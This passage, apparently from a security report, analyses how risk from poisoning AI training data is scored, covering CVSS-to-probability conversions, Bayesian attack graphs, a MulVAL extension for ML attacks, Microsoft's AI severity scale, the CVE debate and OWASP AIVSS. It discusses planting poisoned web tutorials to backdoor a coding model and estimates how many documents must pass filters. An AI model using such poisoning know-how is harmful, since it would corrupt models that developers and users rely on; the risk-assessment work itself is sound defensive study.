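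### Where 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 come from

NIST's *CVSS v2.0 Equations* assigns weights of 0.35, 0.61 and 0.71 to High, Medium and Low access complexity. The exploitability sub-score is 20 times the product of the access complexity weight and two others. The designers chose the weights to make the final scores look right, so 0.71 is not a measured success rate for attempts at Low-complexity exploits.

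The weights have changed between versions of CVSS, and each makes sense only inside its own formula. In version 1, High complexity had a weight of 0.8 and Low a weight of 1.0. According to CVSS-SIG's record of the changes, the group approved a proposal for a middle level, and version 2 has the three weights above. Version 3.1 has only two again, 0.44 and 0.77. The weight for High fell by more than half between versions 1 and 2, although attackers had not become that much worse at difficult exploits. Used as probabilities, the weights give very different answers. The chance of reaching the storage server is 1 with the version 1 weights, 0.68 with those of version 2 and 0.77 with those of version 3.1.

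Researchers also disagree about which part of CVSS to convert. The table shows the results of four conversions for the Apache and MySQL flaws in Singhal and Ou's network. The Apache flaw has a base score of 7.6 and an exploitability sub-score of 4.9, and the MySQL flaw has scores of 8.5 and 6.8.

| Conversion | Used by | Apache flaw | MySQL flaw | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole score divided by 10 | Frigault and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
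| Exploitability divided by 10 | Muñoz-González and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Complexity weight alone | The storage-server example | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Complexity on a new scale (0.2, 0.6, 0.9) | Singhal and Ou | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The highest result is more than five times the lowest, for the same two flaws in the same network. Using the whole score as a probability is the hardest to defend, because a more damaging flaw gets a higher probability of success even if it is no easier to exploit. The exploitability sub-score does concern difficulty, but dividing it by 10 works only in version 2, where the maximum is 10. In version 3.1 the maximum is 3.9, so the easiest flaw to exploit would get a probability of only 0.39. Complexity alone ignores whether the attacker needs a login. Cheng instead uses the individual base metrics, because dependencies between flaws are clearer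 at that level. For instance, if two exploits require the same login, the attacker has to obtain it only once. This addresses how the numbers combine but doesn't turn them into frequencies.

Muñoz-González and colleagues note that CVSS was not meant to estimate the probability of exploitation, and that researchers use it for this "in the absence of better indicators". Where the sub-score gives a probability of 1.0, they lower it to 0.95 by hand because no exploit is certain to work.

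Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues later called the CVSS-based probability "already a rough estimate" that ignores the attacker's skill, knowledge and tools (*Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference*, 2016). They argue that the imprecision matters less than it seems because administrators need only the ranking to decide what to fix first.

The ranking of routes also depends on the conversion. Under the version 2 weights, a route of two Low-complexity steps gets 0.50 and a route of one Medium-complexity step gets 0.61, so the administrator should close the one-step route first. Singhal and Ou's scale gives 0.81 and 0.60, which reverses the order. Changing the conversion doesn't affect the order when one route is easier at every step, but then the administrator has little need to calculate the probabilities.

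Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs most affect the goal's probability. In *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, Matthews, Soudjani and van Moorsel (2021) calculate that probability with each leaf true and then false, and take the difference. In a network much like Singhal and Ou's, with office workstations added, the difference is 0.778 for the MySQL flaw and 0.008 for the workstations' permission to connect to the web server. An analyst can therefore leave the second input as a guess and concentrate on estimating the first. In the storage-server example, the difference is 0.50 for the remote-login flaw, so an error of 0.1 in its probability of 0.35 changes the goal's probability by 0.05.

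### Loops, cycles and the cost of calculation

Arrows in a Bayesian network can never lead back to their starting point, but attack graphs often contain such cycles. Matthews, Mace and colleagues give an example in which an attacker who controls a company's web server can plant a page that infects an employee's workstation. An attacker who starts at the workstation can also go the other way, because the workstation can connect to the web server.

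Poolsappasit and colleagues disregard cycles because they assume attackers never lose access they have gained, so returning to a machine gains them nothing. But attackers may enter a cycle at different points. An arrow that leads one attacker back to a machine they already control may be another's first route to it, and deleting it removes a real route. Matthews, Mace and colleagues instead leave the graph intact and have their algorithm stop when it returns to a state it has already visited. They report reasonable running times on graphs of 15,000 nodes, enough for at least 750 machines with five flaws each.

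In a loop, two paths separate and meet again without any arrow leading backwards. Bayesian networks allow this, but the simple AND and OR products become inaccurate because the paths share a cause. Suppose an attacker must first take over the web server, with probability 0.71, and then has two separate ways into the storage server, each also with probability 0.71. The correct probability of reaching the storage server is 0.71 × (1 − 0.29 × 0.29) = 0.65. Treating the two paths as independent gives 1 − (1 − 0.71 × 0.71)² = 0.75, which is too high because it counts the chance of taking over the web server twice.

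Calculating the correct probabilities can take a lot of memory and time. A table with every combination of 40 yes-or-no variables would take up 8,192 gigabytes, according to Muñoz-González and colleagues' 2015 paper, and each further variable doubles it. They recommend the junction tree algorithm, which groups related variables into clusters and passes results between them. The memory and time it needs depend mainly on the size of the largest cluster. On random graphs of 130 nodes, with at most two arrows into each node, it took less than a second, compared with almost 1,000 seconds for an older method.

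Exact methods still do not scale well to large, densely connected graphs. The 2016 paper uses an approximate method, loopy belief propagation. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes, and its typical error was below 0.03. In a small example, the chance that an attacker takes over the database server is 79.9%. An alarm at the mail server raises it to 84.8%, and patching the flaw that leads from there to the database lowers it to 24.2%. Matthews, Soudjani and van Moorsel prefer random sampling because loopy belief propagation may not settle on the right value.

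An error of 0.03 is small compared with the gap between 0.12 and 0.65 that comes from the choice of conversion. A graph of one poisoning route would probably have a few dozen nodes at most, so an ordinary computer could solve it exactly.

### CVSS as noisy evidence

Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2025, revised 2026), in *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems*, try to use CVSS more cautiously. For a flaw with a CVE number they ignore the CVSS score and take the highest of three indicators of exploitation:

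- the EPSS estimate that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days
- an estimate, built from past EPSS values, that they have already done so
- a value of 1 if the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, and 0 otherwise

One flaw in a solar-power system has a CVSS score of 9.1 but a probability of only 0.0476. Dividing the score by 10 would give 0.91.

For a weakness without a CVE number, none of the three exists. Huang and colleagues then multiply the four exploitability weights of CVSS version 3.1 and treat the product as an unreliable measurement of the true probability. Their example is an attack that destabilises a power grid by manipulating the load. The product is 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.4729, to which they assign a standard deviation of 0.20. They combine it with a prior estimate of 0.5, which has a standard deviation of 0.05. Each number counts in proportion to 1 divided by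 its variance (the square of the standard deviation), so the prior gets a weight of 400 and the measurement a weight of 25:

(400 × 0.5 + 25 × 0.4729) / 425 = 0.4984

The measurement hardly affects the result. The four answers in this example are the easiest that CVSS allows, but with the hardest, the product would be about 0.015 and the result would still be 0.47. Huang and colleagues call 0.5 a "toy" value, but their sensitivity test varies only the reliability of the measurement, not the 0.5. They also don't pass the remaining uncertainty on to the rest of the network.

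The two procedures don't fit together well. Huang and colleagues multiply each probability by 0.75 to account for how feasible an attack is, which gives 0.036 for the flaw with a CVE number and 0.374 for the weakness without one. The second probability is about ten times the first, mostly because nobody has collected data on that weakness. Treating CVSS as noisy evidence is still better than treating it as fact because the analyst must then state a prior, though for poisoning that prior would almost entirely determine the result.

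### What is left without a database entry

A web page that someone might poison has no CVE number, so it has no entry in the NVD. Ordinary networks have the same problem on a smaller scale. In Singhal and Ou's largest example, an employee may visit a malicious website (probability 0.8) or a legitimate one that the attacker has taken over (0.5). Neither event is a software flaw, so the tool's user has to supply both probabilities, perhaps by answering a multiple-choice questionnaire.

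Muñoz-González and colleagues leave out previously unknown flaws, insider attacks and social engineering, which cover much of what a poisoner would do. They point out in both papers that a node for an unknown flaw is easy to add but its probability is hard to choose.

The graph can be built without a database. In the freight-company example, the attacker has to alter a page, the developer has to crawl it, and the page has to pass the filters, so these conditions belong in an AND node. An OR node can represent the alternative route, in which an insider edits the data after filtering. Graf and colleagues' estimate for planted comments was also an AND calculation, but it used measured rates instead of CVSS weights.

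Attack graphs need some changes to model poisoning. A single stolen password may be enough to enter a server, but a backdoor may take hundreds of poisoned documents. Suppose it needs exactly 250, and each planted comment independently has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set, the rate Graf and colleagues estimated. Then 150,000 comments would almost never be enough, but 230,000 almost always would be. The network therefore needs a node for the number of documents that get through, which a yes-or-no node can't represent. The assumption that attackers never lose what they have gained also fails, because later filtering or training may remove the poison. Models that generate data for their successors create a cycle in the graph, which an analyst can avoid by giving each generation of models its own nodes.

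The probabilities at the leaves don't carry over. With High attack complexity, the poisoned web page had a version 3.1 score of 5.9 and an exploitability sub-score of 2.2. Depending on the conversion, its probability would be 0.59, 0.27 or 0.22. None of these can be compared with the 0.13% for a comment, because CVSS doesn't specify whether an attempt is one page, a thousand pages or a year's campaign. A developer could replace some leaf probabilities with test results, such as the rate at which the filters miss planted documents, but there is no such test for the attacker node. If its probability is set to 1, the graph gives the chance that an attempt succeeds. Any lower value is a judgement, like the 0.7 in Poolsappasit and colleagues' example.

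## A 2021 attempt to score attacks on machine learning

An analyst who has no database of probabilities can ask experts instead. Bitton, Maman and colleagues, from Ben-Gurion University in Israel and the Japanese company NEC, did this for attacks on machine learning, including poisoning, in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021). They designed a scoring system modelled on CVSS and extended the attack-graph program MulVAL to use its ratings. They had in mind a company that trains a model on its own data, for example to detect fraud, which explains much of what they concluded about poisoning.

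### A severity score for attack techniques

CVSS scores a flaw in a product. Bitton and colleagues score techniques, such as poisoning a model whose inner workings the attacker doesn't know, so the scorer doesn't have to identify a defective component first. The score has four parts:

- **Attacker model:** what access to the data and the model the attacker needs, and what the attacker must know about them.
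- **Attack impact:** tampering, denial of service or disclosure of information.
- **Attack complexity:** what in the pipeline makes the attack harder, such as data validation or A/B testing (trying a new model on a small share of live data).
- **Attack performance:** how well the technique works.

To weight the attributes, the team used the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare two items at a time instead of rating a long list. For example, they judge whether it is harder for an attacker to obtain data that resembles the training set or control over what the system's sensors pick up, and rate by how much on a nine-level scale. The scoring system has at least 26 attributes, which would make at least 325 pairs, so the experts compare only items on the same level of the hierarchy.

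An invented example shows how the answers become weights. An expert judges model access three times as hard to get as training-data access, and training-data access twice as hard to get as permission to send queries. If the expert also judges model access six times as hard to get as query access, the answers are consistent. The three kinds of access are then in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. If the expert instead judges model access only twice as hard to get as query access, the answers conflict, and the method's consistency ratio rises from 0, the value for perfectly consistent answers, to about 0.12. Bitton and colleagues asked experts to revise their answers if the ratio exceeded 0.1.

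Eight specialists in cybersecurity and attacks on machine learning completed the questionnaire. The team measured the experts' agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.75, above the 0.6 threshold the team uses for strong agreement. With eight experts, this means the average correlation between two experts' rankings is about 0.7. The team then averaged the experts' weights.

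The experts rated the deployed model file as the hardest for an attacker to access. They also rated the training data as difficult to access, but sensor data and similar data from elsewhere as easy. The weights for access and knowledge add up to about 0.50, and those for the three kinds of impact add up to 0.17, whereas CVSS version 3.1 gives more weight to impact.

### Why poisoning scored low

The table gives the scores for some of the techniques. Evasion means altering an input so that a finished model misjudges it.

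| Technique | Severity score |
|---|---|
| Copying a model by querying it | 8.0 |
| Evasion | 6.9 to 7.9 |
| Stealing training data after a break-in | 7.0 |
| Poisoning without inside knowledge of the model | 6.3 to 6.8 |
| Poisoning with full knowledge of the model | 5.6 |

Bitton and colleagues attribute the low scores for poisoning to the attacker's need to write to the training set. That is probably only part of the reason, since theft of training data scores higher than any form of poisoning even though a thief also has to break in and reach the data. But the thief only needs to read the data and doesn't have to know anything about the model. The experts also gave disclosure slightly more weight than tampering (0.081 against 0.066).

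The two poisoning rows differ because of how much the attacker knows about the target model. An attacker with full knowledge can calculate the poison from the target model, but few attackers have that knowledge. Others must design the poison on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target.

### Datasets and retraining in MulVAL

A severity score doesn't show whether an attacker can get write access in a particular network. MulVAL can work that out, but in its standard form it treats a training file like any other file. Bitton and colleagues added facts about which dataset trains which model, which computer stores the dataset, who can write to it, and whether the owner keeps retraining the model. In *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage*, Tayouri, Baum and colleagues (2022) counted 54 new rules in this extension. Of the 38 papers they found that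 extended MulVAL, it was the only one about machine learning.

Each technique becomes a rule with preconditions. The rule for evading a model that the attacker can only query has five, chiefly that the attacker can send queries and knows what the model is for. The rule for poisoning without inside knowledge has ten. Besides the existence of an attacker and a model, it requires that:

- the attacker knows the model's task and has data similar to the training set
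- poison designed on a substitute model also works on the target
- the model is vulnerable to poisoning
- the attacker can write to the training data and to its labels (the correct answers attached to the examples)
- the owner retrains the model continuously
- the attacker can query the finished model

Writing such rules takes a lot of work. *ATAG* (2025) adds another set of rules to MulVAL, for applications built from AI agents. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) uses AI to draft rules for testing the security of websites, because adapting MulVAL to a new domain "remains substantial engineering work". It leaves the accuracy of those rules to future research.

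### Two paths through a small network

Bitton and colleagues demonstrate the extension on an invented company network. A prediction service answers queries from the internet, and a public web server runs a vulnerable version of Apache. Behind a second firewall, a database called the feature store holds the training data, which a training server uses to retrain the model every hour. The second firewall allows the web server to connect to the feature store, which has a flaw that lets an attacker insert database commands.

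The attacker wants the model to predict wrongly on a chosen input. On the evasion path, the attacker poses as a customer, queries the prediction service and adjusts the input until the prediction is wrong. On the poisoning path, the attacker takes over the web server, uses it to reach the feature store, changes the training data through the database flaw and waits for the model to be retrained.

For the two software flaws, the team uses the CVSS version 2 complexity weights (0.35, 0.61 and 0.71) as probabilities. It assigns one of the same three numbers to each attack on the model, according to how well the attack performs. Every other fact, including the existence of an attacker, gets a probability of 1. Risk is the product of these probabilities and the impact, which is 0.33 for tampering and 0.66 for tampering plus denial of service.

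Evasion: 0.61 × 0.33 = 0.20

Poisoning: 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.10

Bitton and colleagues conclude that the company should deal with the evasion path first. Poisoning has twice the impact, but the two break-ins multiply its risk by 0.43, and the lower performance rating (0.35 instead of 0.61) multiplies it by another 0.57.

### What one constant decides

The 0.35 in the poisoning calculation conflicts with the team's own equation. In the 2021 version, the equation assigns 0.35 to High performance and 0.71 to Low, and the team rates this poisoning attack Low. Following the equation gives a different result:

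0.71 × 0.61 × 0.71 × 0.66 = 0.20

The two paths now have the same risk. The equation is probably a copying error. It repeats the one for software flaws, where High refers to complexity and rightly means a lower chance of success, and it keeps the symbol for traditional vulnerabilities. An attack that performs well should have a higher probability, so the demonstration most likely uses the intended value. Still, this one assigned number changes the advice, because a reader who followed the equation would tell the company that both paths were equally urgent.

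A smaller change, to a Medium rating, leaves the ranking intact. Poisoning then comes to 0.17, and the paths tie only if its performance value reaches about 0.70. But the demonstration includes no measured success rate that would rule out 0.70.

An overlapping group of researchers chose quite different values the next year. Habler, Bitton and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network*, assessed attacks on machine learning in mobile-phone networks. They rated the effectiveness of a similar poisoning attack at 0.8, compared with 0.35 in the 2021 demonstration, and that of the same kind of evasion attack at 0.5, compared with 0.61.

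The impact values are not much more reliable. Bitton and colleagues classify this poisoning technique as tampering only, but the demonstration also includes denial of service. They appear to count each kind of impact as one third, although their experts gave tampering nearly three times the weight of denial of service. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the demonstration | Evasion | Poisoning |
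|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Low performance counts as 0.71, as in the equation | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Effectiveness values from Habler and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Poisoning counts as tampering only | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Impact uses the experts' weights, scaled to add up to 1 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Attacker can already write to the training data | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Evasion comes first in three rows and poisoning in two, with one tie. A reasonable analyst might make any of these changes, and most of them come from the researchers' own work.

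### Whether poisoning needs a break-in

The last row of the table leaves out the two break-ins. An attacker needs both in the company network because the training data is behind two firewalls, so the experts were right to call write access difficult. But when a developer trains on the public web, strangers can edit some of the data beforehand without breaking in.

The 2021 taxonomy nearly covers poisoning through web pages. A web page is less like a file in a feature store than like sensor data, which the attacker alters before the system records it, and the experts rated sensor data easy to reach. But the rule for poisoning requires write access to the stored training set. An analyst could add a rule that treats anyone who can edit a page the developer will crawl as having this access.

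Several other preconditions are easier to meet. Pretraining text has no separate labels, so whoever writes the text also controls what the model learns to predict from it. Anyone with a web browser can get data similar to the training set. The attacker in the freight-company example only writes bad tutorials, so they don't need a substitute model. But retraining is harder to rely on. The company's model retrains every hour, whereas a frontier developer may take months to train a successor, and the poison has to be online when the crawler arrives.

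The extra rule would create a new problem by treating it as certain that the page is crawled and passes the filters, because the scheme gives every fact other than a vulnerability a probability of 1. Poisoning would then score 0.23. Multiplying that by Graf and colleagues' 0.13% for a single planted comment would reduce the score to 0.0003. The scheme cannot represent a campaign whose chance of success falls between that of a single comment and certainty.

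The mobile-network study partly tests the premise. Its model learns from signals that phones send, and an attacker can buy a phone. Habler and colleagues therefore rated the training data "Very Easy" to manipulate, and poisoning ranked first, with a risk score of 7.90. This supports the view that the 2021 ranking depended on write access, but other things changed too. The top-ranked attack requires knowledge of the model, which the researchers assumed an attacker could get because the network software is open.

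They also changed the formula for likelihood from the product of the attacker's scores for the required capabilities to their average. If an attack requires four capabilities and the attacker scores 0.8 on three and 0 on the fourth, the attack is impossible and the product is correctly 0, but the average is 0.6.

The experts' premise still holds for some of a frontier developer's data. Preference data and specially written example answers usually stay with the developer and its suppliers, so an outsider would need to break in, bribe someone or get hired. A single score for poisoning can't cover both this data and data from the open web.

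### Agreement and accuracy

Kendall's W measures agreement among experts, so it can't detect a mistaken premise they share. If all eight experts picture a database behind a firewall, they will agree that the database is hard to write to, and W will be high even if the scorer's own data comes from the open web. If three experts rank three attacks and all put the top two in the wrong order, W is 1. If one of them then corrects the mistake, W falls to 0.78.

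The consistency ratio has the same limitation, because it detects only contradictions within one person's answers. Agreement still has some value, because the averaged weights would have represented hardly anyone's opinion if W had been 0.2 instead of 0.75.

Checking accuracy requires a record of real attacks, but *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, a survey of 139 practitioners, begins by noting that researchers know little about how often attacks on machine-learning systems happen in practice.

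A later scheme, *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), relies more on published experiments. A system's owner answers a set of questions, including how easily a particular attacker could compromise the training data. This is a clear improvement for poisoning, because write access is assessed for each system instead of being assumed for all of them. The software multiplies the relevant answers to get a feasibility score for each attack. It then rescales this score, multiplies it by the attack's success rate in academic papers, and combines the result with the impact.

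The success rates have weaknesses. ChatGPT extracted them from the papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications, so a text model may have few close matches. The rates also come from attacks that researchers ran under conditions they chose, and don't measure how often anyone else attempts such attacks.

The rescaling is a bigger reason not to read the result as a probability. It gives the least feasible attack on the list a 0 and the most feasible a 1, so the scores would hardly change if every attack became ten times less feasible. A system's owner can use the scores to compare attacks on that system, but not to estimate the chance that any of them will succeed.

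To evaluate the scheme, Shapira and colleagues applied it to six real systems and showed the results to the systems' developers and to three specialists. After seeing the rankings, the specialists rated the scheme's overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. The evaluation didn't compare the rankings with any record of attacks. A harder test would have been to have the specialists rank the attacks themselves before seeing the software's list.

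## Microsoft and OWASP: severity schemes written for AI

Bitton, Shapira and their colleagues designed their schemes as research. Microsoft uses a severity scale in its everyday work to decide which of the product flaws reported by outsiders to fix first. In 2023 it extended that scale to AI.

### Microsoft's category for poisoning

Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems has four levels: Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. Poisoning falls under model manipulation, a category for attacks during training in which the attacker tampers with the training data (data poisoning) or with the model's architecture, training code or settings (model poisoning). If someone edits the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) after training, Microsoft treats this as ordinary tampering under its older rules.

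The table compares poisoning with some of the other attacks.

| Attack | Circumstances | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Model or data poisoning | The model makes decisions that affect other users, or its output goes directly to them | Critical |
| Model or data poisoning | Only the attacker is affected | Low |
| Prompt injection (planting instructions in a model's input) | Attacker takes another user's data or acts for them, without any click by the user | Critical |
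| Prompt injection | The same, but the user must click something | Important |
| Prompt injection | Attacker only influences the output | Assessed separately as a content issue |
| Reconstructing training data | Confidential / general / public data | Important / Moderate / Low |
| Copying a model by querying it | Confidential / general / public model | Critical / Important / Low |

Severity depends on use because the same poisoned model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. A customer who poisons a copy of a model that nobody else uses harms only themselves. Microsoft's announcement, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, treated such cases as out of scope, but the current table rates them Low.

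A frontier model serves millions of people, so any poisoning of it that meets Microsoft's definition starts at Critical. A backdoor that weakens a freight company's code gets the same rating as one that makes the model praise a brand of shoes. Microsoft also considers how easy an attack is, which may lead it to rate the two differently in practice, but it publishes no rule for this. It grades prompt injection more finely. Prompt injection that only influences an answer gets no severity rating, while poisoning that does the same is rated Critical, possibly because poison stays in the model and reaches every user.

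Microsoft counts an attack as poisoning only if it also has "a demonstrable impact on the final model" that would otherwise be absent. For a backdoor, the reporter has to show that it survives training and that particular inputs trigger it. This requirement keeps out speculative reports, but an outsider can hardly meet it for a frontier model without poisoning the model. A CVSS scorer can rate a poisoned web page before any developer crawls it, but the page doesn't qualify under Microsoft's rule until a model has learned from it.

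### Whether a model can have a CVE

Microsoft's rating is for Microsoft's products. For the rest of the industry to look up a poisoned model or dataset, it would need a public identifier, and the obvious candidate is a CVE number. In a thought experiment, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021), of Carnegie Mellon University, asked how each stage of handling vulnerabilities, from discovery to coordination, would change if flaws in learning algorithms and trained models had CVE numbers.

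The chip-maker NVIDIA, which also publishes models, thinks that models should generally not have them. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* starts from the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. It then asks two questions about any proposed entry:

- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
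- Is the problem specific to this model, so that a number would help users find and fix it?

For most attacks, NVIDIA answers no to both questions. It compares them to SQL injection, in which an attacker sends commands to a database through a badly written website. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the website. Likewise, a model that misreads a manipulated image is only applying what it learned, and the application around it should have limited who could send inputs and what they could send. If malicious code runs when a program loads a model file, the flaw is in the loading software.

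Deliberate poisoning is the one borderline case. An attacker who plants a backdoor produces a specific set of weights with a reproducible fault, and NVIDIA accepts that this "may warrant CVE-level tracking". Even then, NVIDIA often prefers supply-chain measures, such as checking where data came from.

The answer to NVIDIA's second question depends on the part of the supply chain. A CVE number would clearly help with a poisoned model file that thousands of companies have downloaded, since each could check whether it has the file and delete it. With a closed model, only the developer can replace the weights, though customers might still want to know which version to avoid. NVIDIA puts poisoned datasets under supply-chain problems that don't need a CVE, which is harder to accept because a dataset on a sharing site is also a specific file, and a public number would be one way to warn everyone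 who trained on it. A CVE suits a poisoned web page less well because nobody installs the page as a product.

The security company Palo Alto Networks disagrees and wants the CVE Program to adapt to AI threats, including poisoning. Its *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* cites a US government plan that encourages companies to share known AI vulnerabilities through existing channels. In *No CVE, no problem*, Keller, who works for the security vendor Zafran, says that without a common standard, companies report AI flaws inconsistently and fix them unevenly. Both firms would benefit from a longer list of vulnerabilities to manage, just as NVIDIA would benefit if its models stayed off it.

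*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) analysed the AI-related CVE entries published between 2021 and 2025 and sorted them into flaws not specific to AI, supply-chain flaws and attacks on the AI itself. The dispute is mainly over what the last group should include.

The CVE Program has moved slowly on AI. In January 2025 a working group told the program's overseers, the CVE Board (2025), that it was still clarifying when AI flaws should get a CVE number. By October it had drafted a playbook that concentrated on prompt injection and on flaws in loading model files, but the program doesn't appear to have published a final version. The group also told the Board that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's view. More than 700 people registered for a forum on AI that the CVE Program (2026) held in July 2026,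 but it focused on the large number of software flaws that AI tools now find. Participants reached no clear consensus on wider changes to the program.

For now, a developer can't expect to find poisoned models or datasets listed the way software flaws are. A change of policy would help people clean up after a discovery and would slowly build a record of cases. It would be less help to a developer about to start a training run, because a poisoned model or dataset can be given a number only after someone discovers it.

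### The first AIVSS draft

OWASP began its *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* because it considered CVSS insufficient for AI. An early draft kept the access metrics of CVSS version 3.1, such as attack vector and attack complexity, with the same weights. It added nine AI factors, including model robustness, data sensitivity, the importance of the system's decisions, and governance. The scorer rates each factor from 0 (no known vulnerability) to 1 (severe, with little or no protection), multiplies the nine ratings together, and then multiplies the result by 1.0 to 1.5 for the model's complexity.

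Multiplication gives strange results here. Suppose a system is in poor shape on every count and scores 0.8 on all nine factors.

0.8⁹ = 0.134

OWASP would rate a single factor of 0.8 as critical or high and one of 0.13 as low. The largest complexity multiplier raises the total only to 0.20. Perfect model robustness sets that factor to 0, which makes the whole product 0 even if anyone on the internet can edit the training data.

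Multiplying suits the steps of a single attack, but most of the nine factors are not such steps, and a serious weakness in data handling may be enough by itself. If the 0.8s were independent chances of failure, any one of which was sufficient, the combined score would be 1 − 0.2⁹, or almost exactly 1. This method isn't right either, because the ratings aren't probabilities, but multiplying them gives only 0.13, so the score depends heavily on the rule for combining them.

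The draft did include useful questions about poisoning. Under data sensitivity, the scorer assesses whether anyone could alter the data undetected and how well the developer can trace its origin. Provenance scores about 0.5 if the dataset's sources are documented but its processing is unclear, and about 0.9 if its origin is unknown.

### Version 0.8

OWASP then narrowed the project to AI agents. In *Decoding the Future of AI Security*, Ken Huang introduced version 0.5, which covers ten core risks for agents, as the work of more than 100 contributors. Version 0.8, apparently the latest, came out on March 19, 2026, according to Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026).

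The nine factors and their product are gone. OWASP now starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds an amount for what the agent can do, called the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS):

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds the ratings of ten features of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier depends on exploit maturity, as in CVSS 4.0, and is 1.00 for Attacked, 0.97 for Proof-of-Concept and 0.50 for Unreported. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong, tested protection. The final score uses the same Low to Critical bands as CVSS.

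Adding the features avoids the collapse to 0.13. A system with 0.8 in every feature, if the scale allowed it, would close about 78% of the gap between its CVSS score and 10.

### Scoring one poisoned dataset

Suppose an attacker has put the freight-company tutorials into a public dataset, and a developer trains a model on that dataset. The answers about access are the same as for the poisoned web page, and the quality filters count as an attack requirement in CVSS 4.0. If the only impact counted is High damage to the model's integrity, the base score is 8.2.

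The factor sum depends on the product built on the model. The next table shows ratings for two hypothetical products, a chatbot that only answers questions and a coding agent that can release software without approval.

| Feature | What earns a 1 | Chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts on critical systems without human approval | 0 | 1 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0 | 1 |
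| Language | Plain-language instructions drive its actions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Context | Wide range of signals drives its decisions | 0 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies a lot, with weak guards | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 | 1 |
| Persistence | Remembers across sessions | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Identity | Can take on other roles or permissions | 0 | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent | Coordinates with many other agents | 0 | 0.5 |
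| Self-modification | Can change its tools, or write and run code | 0 | 1 |
| **Sum** | | **2.5** | **7.5** |

Published poisoning experiments justify a threat multiplier of 0.97. With no proven protection, the mitigation factor is 1.

Chatbot: 8.2 + 1.8 × 0.25 × 0.97 = 8.64, which rounds to 8.6 (High)

Coding agent: 8.2 + 1.8 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 9.51, which rounds to 9.5 (Critical)

The direction makes sense because a backdoor in an agent that releases code can do more harm than one in a chatbot, whose user may read the answer before acting on it. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each one affects the scores.

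| Case | CVSS | AIVSS | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, as above | 8.2 | 9.5 | Critical |
| Damage to integrity is Low | 6.3 | 9.0 | Critical |
| No known exploit | 8.2 | 8.9 | High |
| Strong mitigation | 8.2 | 6.4 | Medium |
| Chatbot with strong mitigation | 8.2 | 5.8 | Medium |

For a capable agent, the flaw itself has little effect on the AIVSS score. With a factor sum of 7.5 and a multiplier of 0.97, the formula simplifies to 7.275 + 0.2725 × CVSS. Any flaw in the coding agent, however trivial, therefore scores at least 7.3 without mitigation, and a difference of 1.9 points between two CVSS scores shrinks to 0.5. OWASP intends something like this. In one of its examples, an attack that gradually shifts an assistant's goals scores 2.1 in CVSS and 7.1 in AIVSS, and OWASP concludes that the owner should restrict the agent before trying to patch the flaw. But AIVSS is less useful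 than CVSS to a team choosing between several flaws in the same agent.

Mitigation affects the score more than all the agent features together. Strong protection takes 3.1 points off the coding agent's score, whereas the features can add at most 1.8. Mitigation also reduces the CVSS part, so the protected chatbot scores below the 8.2 that OWASP describes as a floor. OWASP chose the value of 0.67 for strong protection by consensus and calls it provisional. A scorer would struggle to justify that value for poisoning, because strong protection has to be validated, and it is hard to validate a defence against a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

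OWASP's threat multiplier is almost as high for a demonstrated attack as for an active one, because attacks on agents are often plain text that anyone can reuse at once. This reasoning applies only partly to poisoning, since an attacker can reuse poisoned tutorials just as easily but must then wait for a crawl and a training run.

### Agents and base models

OWASP lists tampering with training datasets under supply-chain risk. In one of its scenarios, which closely resembles the freight example, a public coding model contains a backdoor, and a particular phrase makes it insert code that bypasses security. In the supply-chain case that OWASP scores, however, an attacker slips malicious code into a software library, and the code takes over the host computer as soon as the agent starts. That case scores 9.3 in CVSS and 9.7 in AIVSS, but neither score applies to a dataset that only influences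 what a model learns. OWASP also scores a case in which an attacker poisons a database of documents that the agent consults while working. The database's owner can remove the bad documents without retraining the model.

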